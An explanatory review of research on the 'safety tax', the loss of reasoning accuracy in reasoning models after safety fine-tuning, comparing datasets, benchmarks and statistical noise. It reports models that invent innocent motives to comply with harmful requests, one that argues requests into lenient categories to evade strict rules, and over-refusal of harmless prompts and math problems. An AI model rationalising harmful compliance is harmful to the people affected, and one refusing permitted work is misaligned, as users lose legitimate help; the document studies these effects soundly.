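# How safety fine-tuning affects the reasoning ability of large reasoning models

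## Reasoning models, safety fine-tuning and how a loss of accuracy is measured

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. The best-known early examples are OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Older chat models would also work step by step if the user asked them to, but reasoning models do so without being asked. This difference comes from training. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that most reasoning models have much the same structure as chat models.

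Developers often train reasoning models further to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety fine-tuning. Since early 2025, researchers have disputed whether this training makes the models worse at mathematics, science and coding. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave this loss its name. Much of the dispute is about differences of a few percentage points, so it matters how the training works and how precisely the tests measure accuracy.

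### How a model learns to reason

The simpler route is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with fixed example responses and adjusts the model's weights so that each token (a word or piece of a word) in those responses becomes more probable. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did this with only 1,000 questions. The example responses included reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, which served as the teacher model, meaning the model whose outputs another learns to imitate. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, and accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. A grader judged only about half of the example solutions correct, which suggests that the model learned a way of working more than a set of facts. Since a thousand examples can raise accuracy this much, a thousand safety examples could plausibly undo part of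 the gain.

The other route is reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, made popular. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the result: a mathematical answer against the known solution, code by running it on test cases. Their algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case, and compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

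A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns one point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer gets an A of +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. This method, used without any example traces, raised accuracy on the same contest from 15.6% to 77.9%.

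GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, and the measure of drift is the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they become more different. It is not symmetric, so swapping P and Q can change its value. If a model gives two possible next tokens 50% each and a retrained copy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 with the retrained copy as P and 0.51 with the original as P. The DeepSeek team gave the penalty a very small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted more than how far it drifted in total.

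GRPO is an on-policy method, which means the model learns from responses it produces during training. SFT on a fixed set of responses is off-policy. Those responses may contain text the model would hardly ever have written, which is one reason to suspect that SFT does more damage than GRPO.

Besides the objective, fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the model they change. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 adjustable values instead of 16.8 million.

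### Why a safety stage follows

Reasoning training tends to weaken refusals. *Are Smarter LLMs Safer?* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to report this, and *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) later measured it across many open models. Those models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before reasoning training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. The training data covered harmless subjects such as mathematics and code, and the effect appeared with both SFT and reinforcement learning. The models could still recognise harm after this training, answering "unsafe" 95 to 99% of the time when asked directly whether the same requests were safe. In many cases the reasoning trace included an innocent motive for the request, for example that a user who wants to steal credit card details is a security professional testing a shop's defences.

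DeepSeek responded with a second round of reinforcement learning, in which a separate model, trained on 106,000 labelled examples, provided the reward for harmless responses. This round still included the mathematics and coding problems. Academic experiments often train a finished reasoning model on safety examples alone, so a loss of accuracy in them might not occur when a developer combines safety training with reasoning problems.

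### What counts as a safety tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a paper that proposes a reinforcement learning method for safety training, give the clearest definition. Let J(θ) be the average score of a model with weights θ on a set of harmless reasoning problems. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, J is simply accuracy. Let θ₀ be the weights before safety fine-tuning and θ the weights after it. The safety tax is

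T = max( J(θ₀) − J(θ), 0 )

The tax is the drop in a model's accuracy from its level just before safety fine-tuning. The baseline is the reasoning model at that point, not the chat model it was made from. A model that falls from 60% to 53% has a tax of 7 points, and one that rises from 60% to 62% has none. The tax is measured on a particular set of problems, so the same model can have a large tax in mathematics and none in coding.

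The survey by Wang and colleagues defines the term differently, as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. This definition assumes a loss, whereas the formula allows a tax of zero, and experiments can show whether anyone has achieved it. But the formula leaves out how much the training improved safety. A safety stage that changed nothing would also have a tax of zero, so the tax means little without a safety score beside it.

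### The tests

AIME 2024 is the smallest of the usual mathematics tests and one of the hardest. It consists of the 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is almost never right. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems in its test set. For science, most studies use GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with doctorates in the field scored 69.7%. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and a score of 35% is only about 10 percentage points better than chance.

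HumanEval consists of 164 problems that each require a short Python function, and MBPP has similar problems that require simple Python programs. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from recent programming contests, so researchers can pick ones that appeared after a model's training data ended. In all three, the generated code has to pass test cases.

Easy tests can miss a loss of reasoning ability. Sun and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 before any safety training, and it scored 94.0% on MATH-500 but 50.0% on LiveCodeBench. If safety fine-tuning made the model worse only at the hardest problems, its MATH-500 score might barely change.

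Safety is usually measured by the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, as scored by a classifier. BeaverTails is a large collection of questions and answers labelled for harm, with its own classifier. Huang and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 of its questions. Yong and Bach used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests. HarmBench is a list of harmful tasks that researchers often combine with automated attacks. WildJailbreak disguises harmful requests, for example as role-play, in ways modelled on real users' tricks.

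Harmful-answer rates from different papers cannot safely be compared, even when they use the same test, because the papers can score answers differently. On StrongREJECT, Yong and Bach had a language model rate the harmfulness of each final answer from 1 to 5, ignoring the reasoning trace, whereas Sun and colleagues used Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier.

A model that refuses everything would score very well on all of these tests, so XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 truly harmful ones for contrast. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a DeepSeek-R1 model without safety fine-tuning refused 3% of the harmless prompts, while RealSafe-R1, a version with safety fine-tuning, refused 61%.

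### How large a difference has to be

A test is a sample. The thirty AIME problems stand in for all the problems of that kind that someone might have set, and another thirty would have given another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n right-or-wrong questions as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model that scores 40% in one run of AIME, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089, or about 9 percentage points. For a model that scores 55% on GPQA Diamond, it is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 198) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points. The accuracies in the table are examples, and the last column shows 1.96 standard errors in either direction.

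| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 40% | 8.9 | ±17.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 55% | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 80% | 3.1 | ±6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 90% | 1.3 | ±2.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90% | 0.8 | ±1.6 |

A safety tax is a difference between two scores, and both are noisy. Both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so the standard error of the difference is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. Independent errors would make it √2 times the standard error of a single score, or nearly 13 points on AIME. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the difference is about as large as that of a single score. By that rule, a drop must reach roughly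 18 points on AIME (between five and six questions) or about 7 points on GPQA to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

Those thresholds are hard to reach. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 20 of the 30 AIME problems before safety training. Seven versions with different kinds of safety training solved between 17 and 21. These differences are too small to show, from AIME alone, that any of the seven is better or worse than the original.

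Setting negative taxes to zero biases the average tax upward. If safety fine-tuning had no effect, about half of all single-run comparisons on AIME would still show a fall in accuracy and the other half would count as zero, so the average tax would be about 3.6 points (0.4 times the standard error). The signed difference is therefore better for averages over several models or tests.

### What averaging eight answers cures

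Many papers have the model answer every question eight times and report the average accuracy. This measurement has two sources of error. A reasoning model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, which Wang calls prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions. Averaging K answers per question divides the variance from prediction noise by K but does not change the data noise.

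Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Prediction noise, the random variation between a model's answers to the same question, then accounts for two thirds of the variance. Averaging K answers per question reduces the total variance to a fraction (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-answer value, which is 42% for eight answers. On a 30-question test, eight answers per question reduce the standard error from about 9 percentage points to about 6, and it stays above 5 however many answers are sampled.

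A model's accuracy can vary considerably between runs of the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between single runs, with the largest on the smallest tests. Averaging eight runs reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three such averages for the small model Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 were 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9%, with no training in between. A paper that measured 47.5% before safety fine-tuning and 42.9% after it would have reported a 4.6-point loss of accuracy.

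Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes its most probable next token, does not replace averaging over repeated runs. Muennighoff and colleagues scored their models this way, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a question that the model would otherwise solve 60% of the time becomes a certain success, and one it would solve 40% of the time becomes a certain failure. This can shift the noise from the answers to the choice of questions, and averaging over repeated answers does not reduce that noise. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) adds that some models' output varies even at temperature 0.

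Pairing helps with data noise by subtracting the two models' scores question by question and calculating the error from those differences. According to Wang, two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval for the difference to be significant with one answer per question and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging several answers per question lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing should work well for comparing a model before and after safety fine-tuning, since the two versions have so much in common. But it requires both versions' scores on every question, which a table of averages does not contain.

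Sampling eight answers from one trained model does not measure how much the score would change if the training were repeated with the same data in a different order. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of work on small reasoning models, warns that part of AIME 2024 was in the models' original training data, and that some models can complete half of the problem statements from memory. For those models the test partly measures recall, so a change in the score after safety fine-tuning may not reflect a change in reasoning.

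## Before-and-after tests of safety fine-tuning

The dispute over whether safety fine-tuning weakens reasoning began with two papers in early 2025. In February, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *SafeChain* that fine-tuning made two reasoning models safer without reducing their accuracy in mathematics and coding. In March, Huang and colleagues trained other models on part of the same data and found lower scores on every reasoning test they ran.

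Earlier work on chat models had already found that training on human preferences made the models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, an effect researchers called an alignment tax. Wang and colleagues review this work in their survey.

### Long safety traces and no clear loss

Jiang and colleagues wanted safety examples that resemble what a reasoning model already writes. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak in four equal groups: plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, harmless prompts that sound harmful, and harmless prompts that look like disguised attacks. A 70-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family wrote five responses to each prompt, and the classifier Llama Guard checked them. If Llama Guard judged all five safe, the researchers kept the prompt and one randomly chosen response. The process produced 40,000 examples and cost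 about $200. Responses to harmful prompts failed the check more often, so 22,112 of the remaining prompts (55%) were harmless.

For comparison, the SafeChain paper introduces a second dataset, WJ-40K, which pairs the same 40,000 prompts with responses from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that writes no reasoning trace. Responses average 250 tokens in WJ-40K and 1,049 in SafeChain.

Jiang and colleagues used SFT to train two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-7B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-8B). They trained each for two epochs (full passes over the data) at a learning rate (which scales each weight update) of 1e-5. All figures in the table are percentages. The harmful-answer rates are 100 minus the percentage of responses that Llama Guard judged safe.

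| Test | R1-7B before | + SafeChain | + WJ-40K | R1-8B before | + SafeChain | + WJ-40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| MBPP | 38.9 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 17.4 |
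| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 63.6 | 46.6 | 4.8 | 53.4 | 37.7 | 1.9 |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 50.4 | 38.8 | 3.2 | 51.2 | 37.2 | 2.8 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest | 3.2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that SafeChain preserved performance on all six reasoning tests and might improve it, citing MATH-500, where R1-7B solved 417 of the 500 problems before training and 418 after. R1-8B fell from 433 to 416 on the same test, a drop just large enough to be statistically significant if the standard error of a difference is about that of a single score.

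The larger gains are hard to attribute to better reasoning. On HumanEval, R1-7B gained 24 points from training on SafeChain and 23 from training on WJ-40K, which contains no reasoning traces. A likelier explanation is that R1-7B was getting stuck in loops before safety fine-tuning, in which case almost any further training on responses that end might have helped. The team scored every model at temperature 0, where reasoning models tend to repeat themselves, and added a repetition penalty on the coding tests for that reason. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that random sampling reduced such repetition and raised scores, both for its own model and for the model it started from.

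R1-8B's jump on AIME, from 5 problems to 13, probably started from a score that understated its ability. Before training, it beat R1-7B on MATH-500 but solved fewer than half as many AIME problems. GSM8K, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench have no such anomalies, and on those three tests SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points for R1-7B and 1.1 for R1-8B. These results are decent evidence that the training did little harm to these models' reasoning, but not that safety fine-tuning improves reasoning.

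SafeChain also didn't make the models very safe. R1-7B still gave harmful responses to 47% of the StrongREJECT requests, although the scoring was strict because Llama Guard read the trace together with the answer. WJ-40K lowered the rate to 5%, but it also cut LiveCodeBench accuracy by about 25 points for R1-7B and 23 for R1-8B. People cite the SafeChain paper as evidence that there is no safety tax, but its WJ-40K results show a large one. Both datasets used the same prompts and training recipe, so the responses must have caused the difference. The WJ-40K responses, which GPT-3.5 wrote, were shorter, had no trace and came from a different family of models, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

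### A six-word reasoning trace

Huang and colleagues built a dataset with much shorter reasoning. They took BeaverTails questions paired with refusals and put the same short reasoning trace before every refusal. The published dataset, *DirectRefusal*, contains 1,000 such examples with labels for 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. The table shows one beside a SafeChain example.

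| | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Say something bad" | A request for classified details of FBI investigations and encryption methods |
| Reasoning trace | "I should not answer this question!" | About 280 words on why someone might ask, what the law says, what harm could follow and how to word a polite refusal. The second paragraph begins: "First, I should consider why someone would ask for this." |
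| Answer | A refusal, with an offer of other help | A refusal that gives legal and ethical reasons, with an offer of other help |

An experiment without any training had already given a reason to expect the short trace to work. Jiang and colleagues forced models to begin with an empty trace, a method they call ZeroThink, and R1-7B's harmful-answer rate on StrongREJECT fell from 63.6% to 0.3%. Part of that fall is automatic, because an empty trace contains nothing for the classifier to flag. But about 37% of the answers the DeepSeek-R1 models gave after normal reasoning were unsafe even when scored separately from their traces, so skipping the trace must have made the answers safer too.

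ZeroThink can be turned off for a mathematics problem. Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal trains a similar behavior into the model's weights, and none of the dataset's 1,000 examples contains a question that warrants a long reasoning trace.

### Losses in three 32-billion-parameter models

The main target model in *Safety Tax* was s1.1-32B. Muennighoff and colleagues made it a week after releasing s1, by having DeepSeek-R1 write new traces for their 1,000 questions and training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, on them. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on either DirectRefusal or 1,000 SafeChain examples, all of them plain harmful requests. They used supervised fine-tuning of all the model's weights for five epochs, with a learning rate of 5e-5. On eight processors, training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain.

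| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (before reasoning training) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (before safety fine-tuning) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

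The loss with DirectRefusal is far too large to be noise. Average accuracy fell by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added, and the model ended up below the original chat model on all three tests. The cause is less clear, because Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and harmful answers, but not how often the model refused mathematics problems or how long its traces on them were. A model that replied to an AIME problem with "I should not answer this question!" would score zero on it even if its reasoning ability were intact. The user gets no solution in either case, but the remedies would differ, because training on a few harmless examples might reduce unnecessary refusals without repairing damaged reasoning.

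With SafeChain, the model's average score fell by 7.1 points. Nearly half of that drop comes from AIME, where the model solved three fewer problems. It also answered 14 fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, which is at the threshold of significance, and 21 fewer of the 500 MATH-500 questions, which is clearly above it. Under the same assumption about standard errors, the average would have to fall by about 6.3 points to be significant, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If every question counts equally, instead of every test, accuracy fell by 5.2 points, from 586 correct answers out of 728 to 548.

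The scores also depend heavily on how the tests were run. Muennighoff and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 84.0% on MATH-500, while Huang and colleagues measured the same model at 65.2% using the same evaluation software. This 19-point gap is much larger than the SafeChain loss. It doesn't invalidate before-and-after comparisons within one paper, where the settings stay the same. But if the gap comes from something like how the software recognises a final answer, a change in how the model formats its answers could look like a change in reasoning.

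Huang and colleagues illustrate the results with a BeaverTails request for the Spanish equivalent of the English "f word". The original s1.1-32B found a fitting word after a trace of more than 700 words. The SafeChain version wrote a shorter trace, listed some other swear words and wrongly concluded that Spanish has no direct equivalent. The DirectRefusal version refused. The researchers suggest that weaker reasoning may explain the wrong answer, but a single example can't establish this. The classifier marked both answers that contained swear words as harmful, so the harmful-answer rate includes answers to some mild requests.

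They repeated the experiment with two more reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, and tested these only on GPQA.

| Target model | Safety data | GPQA before | GPQA after | Change | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 58.59 | 51.52 | −7.07 | 60.4 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.59 | 35.35 | −23.24 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
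| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | 55.56 | 54.55 | −1.01 | 50.7 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DirectRefusal | 55.56 | 40.40 | −15.16 | 50.7 | 6.3 |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 49.49 | 41.41 | −8.08 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 49.49 | 34.85 | −14.64 | 29.5 | 1.2 |

DirectRefusal substantially lowered the reasoning accuracy of all three models. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1.01 points, or two questions. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this is because another DeepSeek-R1 model wrote the SafeChain responses, so the text was close to what the target model would have written. This is plausible because training on familiar text should change the weights less. It would also explain why the DeepSeek model's harmful-answer rate fell by only 9 points, compared with 30 for s1.1-32B. A smaller experiment by Jiang and colleagues is consistent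 with this explanation. When R1-7B itself wrote a fifth of the SafeChain responses, training on the modified set left it less safe than training on the original set (56% harmful answers on StrongREJECT instead of 47%).

The conjecture has two problems as an explanation of these figures. First, s1.1-32B had also learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's traces, yet it lost 7 points. The DeepSeek model may have lost less because it had learned from more examples, about 800,000 compared with 1,000 for s1.1-32B. Second, the difference between the two losses may be noise, since it is only 12 questions, or 6 points, with a standard error of about 5 points. Later work, including *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), took up the idea of a mismatch between the safety data and the target model.

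### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Huang and colleagues infer from these results that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. They limit the claim to a pipeline in which safety fine-tuning follows reasoning training as a separate stage. Wang and colleagues omit that limit when they define the tax as inevitable.

Even this limited claim is broader than the experiments support. All three target models have 32 billion parameters and descend from the same Qwen2.5 model. (Huang and colleagues describe all three as trained from the chat version, but Jiang and colleagues list the DeepSeek model as built on the plain version. This affects the comparison with the chat model's 40.40%, but not the tax.) The researchers used only SFT for training, and they say the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

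The training data seem a more serious limitation. Every example in both 1,000-example sets pairs a harmful request with a safe response. A model that learned to refuse everything would fit DirectRefusal perfectly, because the set contains no harmless questions for it to answer. Safety datasets often include harmless prompts to prevent this. SafeChain includes them too, but Huang and colleagues selected only its harmful prompts.

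They also tried only one recipe, training s1.1-32B for five epochs at a learning rate of 5e-5, which is five times the rate in the SafeChain paper. Perhaps the model had already learned to refuse after one epoch, and the other four only damaged its reasoning. To show a trade-off, one would want to vary the learning rate or the number of epochs and plot accuracy against harmful answers at each setting. If no setting gave a safe model with its reasoning intact, the trade-off could fairly be called "unavoidable" for that dataset and model, but not for safety fine-tuning in general.

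Losses in reasoning did not always come with gains in safety. With SafeChain, LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer: its harmful-answer rate went from 29.5% to 30.5%, a difference well within the noise. Where safety did improve, the loss in reasoning varied a great deal. SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's harmful-answer rate by 29.6 points, with a 7-point loss on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered LIMO-32B's rate by a similar 28.3 points, but with twice the GPQA loss. The comparison is imperfect because the models and their starting rates differ, but it hardly suggests a fixed ratio between safety gained and reasoning lost.

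### How both papers could be right

Huang and colleagues write that their SafeChain result contradicts the one by Jiang and colleagues. Both experiments used a dataset called SafeChain, but they otherwise had little in common.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | R1-7B and R1-8B | s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, LIMO-32B |
| SafeChain examples | 40,000 | 1,000 |
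| Share with harmless prompts | 55% | None |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 5e-5 |
| Reasoning tests | Three in mathematics, three in coding | Two in mathematics, one in science |
| Safety tests | StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak | BeaverTails |

The results are compatible where the experiments overlap. Both teams trained DeepSeek's own distilled models on SafeChain and found little or no loss in reasoning. The loss was about a point or less on the three steadier tests at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and one point on GPQA at 32 billion. Huang and colleagues did measure losses with SafeChain, but in s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, which Jiang and colleagues never tested. Both teams also found large losses after training on short responses, whether these came from GPT-3.5 or had the fixed six-word trace. In both papers, models trained on the data that harmed reasoning least still gave many harmful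 answers.

The amount of safety training doesn't explain why the SafeChain results differ. Jiang and colleagues trained their models on 80,000 examples, counting repeats, while Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 5,000. Jiang's models still lost less reasoning ability. The remaining candidate explanations are the learning rate, the missing harmless prompts and the target models.

Harmless prompts can't fully protect reasoning ability, because WJ-40K had as many of them as SafeChain and still severely reduced accuracy on LiveCodeBench. They may help only when the responses include long reasoning, which also trains the model to reason at length. Another possibility is that s1.1-32B's reasoning ability was fragile, since it had learned to reason from only a thousand examples, while R1-7B and R1-8B came from the same series as the DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples.

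Neither paper changes one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Training s1.1-32B on all 40,000 SafeChain examples at the lower learning rate would show whether that model is especially prone to losing reasoning ability. Training R1-7B on the 1,000 harmful examples at the higher rate would test the effect of the data and training recipe. Other teams later trained models on both datasets, but mostly as baselines for their own new methods.

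## Dataset papers that report little or no loss

Between April and August 2025, five papers reported that reasoning models could become much safer with little or no loss of accuracy. Each introduced its own dataset or training method. The only reasoning models trained in these papers were DeepSeek's distilled models, a family that had also lost little reasoning ability when trained on SafeChain.

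### Traces that work from a rule

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model safety with a thousand examples, because that number had been enough to teach a model to reason. They pooled 529,816 harmful requests from 18 public collections and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm, privacy and criminal behavior. The team wrote a short policy for each category, drawing on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1 then answered every request, using a prompt that contained the relevant policy and instructions to cite the parts that applied.

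The finished training example contains the request, the trace and the answer, but not the policy, so a model trained on it has to learn to recall the policy's rules.

GPT-4o graded every response from 0 to 10 on its safety, its use of relevant rules and the soundness of its reasoning. Only 2,368 responses got full marks on all three. The team then removed examples from over-represented categories and sources until 1,000 were left.

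In one of these examples, a user wants to find out where witnesses live or work to harass or threaten them. Under the three rules of the policy on harassment and hate, the model should refuse to produce hateful or harassing content, may discuss hate speech in an academic or critical context, and should ask about the purpose of an ambiguous request. In a trace of about 140 words, the model restates the request, decides that the harassment policy applies and cites a rule: "Section 1 says I should refuse any request that involves attacking or threatening individuals." It then notes that the user's intent is clear, decides to add a remark about other people's privacy and safety, and rules out giving any information. The answer is a short refusal with that remark.

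The cited rule fits the request only loosely, since it covers hateful or harassing content, with an insult as its example, and this user wants people's whereabouts. The model can learn a procedure from the example more than the rule's text. The procedure is to find a rule, check the request against it and choose a response. DirectRefusal's six-word trace contains no such check. A model that applied the procedure to a mathematics problem would find no rule against answering and could go on to solve it, which is one reason to expect a smaller loss of reasoning than with DirectRefusal.

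Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, also tried giving DeepSeek-R1 a policy for each category, but found that it sometimes avoided a strict rule by arguing that the request belonged in a more lenient category. They instead gave it a simpler instruction to watch for illegal or unethical risks while thinking and to refuse explicitly if they were obvious. They chose only requests that any model should refuse and discarded responses without a clear refusal. This left 15,000 examples, 10,000 with plain requests and 5,000 with disguised ones.

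Zhang and colleagues attribute the small loss of reasoning ability they report to the source of the training traces. Huang and colleagues gave the same explanation for the DeepSeek model's small loss with SafeChain. But Zhang's team did not train on traces from any other model for comparison.

### A one-sentence assessment

*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models can recognise harmful requests when asked directly, as Yong and Bach also found. It concludes that the models fail to use this knowledge while reasoning. In a test of this, every request included an instruction to decide whether it was harmful before responding. Without any training, R1-7B's average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 54.6%.

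Their dataset builds this decision into the trace, which has three steps:

- Understanding: the model restates the request in one sentence, taken from an existing SafeChain trace.
- Harm assessment: one sentence by GPT-4o, beginning "I think this instruction is", gives a verdict and a reason.
- Solution: for a harmful request, a fixed sentence says that no further consideration is necessary, and the example ends there without an answer. For a harmless one, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model supplies a real solution and answer.

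The dataset contains 900 harmful and 100 harmless examples according to In and colleagues, although *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports 859 harmful ones. The examples average 171 tokens, compared with 359 for STAR-1.

The three steps protected reasoning in R1-7B. Training on refusals without them lowered its average reasoning score from 72.6% to 55.8%, while training on the structured traces lowered it only to 69.8%. Neither version included harmless examples. The gap was smaller for R1-8B, which started at 58.1% and scored 54.1% after training on plain refusals and 58.7% after training on structured traces. Adding the 100 harmless examples hardly changed reasoning in either model, but R1-7B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 4.1% to 17.1%.

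### An eight-token cue

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained the models on even less text. They taught each model to begin its trace with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. They did not train on anything after that phrase, so the model continues in its own way. Training took 4.1 minutes for R1-7B and 1.5 minutes for R1-8B.

The wording of the cue made a large difference. The team trained R1-8B with two blunter cues, using the same settings.

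| Cue | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | Harmful answers, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 | 36.2 |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 84.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 7.7 |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 75.8 | 42.9 | 36.7 | 2.0 |
| "I think it's a harmful request" | 47.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 | 2.7 |

SafePath trains R1-8B for 20 steps on 80 examples, half of which are mathematics problems with full solutions. Such short training is unlikely to make a model forget so much mathematics, so the loss more likely occurs because the model also writes its cues on harmless problems. The SafePath model wrote its cue an average of 0.22 times per MATH-500 problem. In one example, all three models wrote their cues on a word problem about exchange rates. The SafePath model then solved the problem, and the other two refused.

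So at least part of the reasoning loss measured in these tests is probably due to refusals. The DirectRefusal results of Huang and colleagues had not ruled this out. Jeung and colleagues did not count refusals, so it is unknown how much of the loss they explain.

Training with the milder cue also reduced math accuracy. R1-8B solved 32 fewer MATH-500 problems after SafePath training, a drop of 6.4 points that is too large to be noise. The cue itself may be responsible, because inserting it into the model's traces without SafePath training lowered the score by 9.8 points. R1-7B lost only 0.4 points on MATH-500 after training.

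### Extra training signals

In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the STAR-1 examples but changed the training objective. They also used 915 harmless examples the STAR-1 team had made to reduce over-refusal. They had noticed that a trace usually starts by restating the request, and that the next sentence, which they call the key sentence, tends to determine whether the response is safe. A key sentence such as "Hmm, this is concerning" usually leads to a refusal. If the model starts on the task instead, it usually complies.

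The restatement often contains enough information to recognise the harm. Zhou and colleagues collected 148 restatements from successful attacks on an R1-8B model trained on STAR-1. When they asked the same model to judge the requests from these restatements alone, it was right 80.4% of the time. SafeKey therefore adds two terms to the usual training loss:

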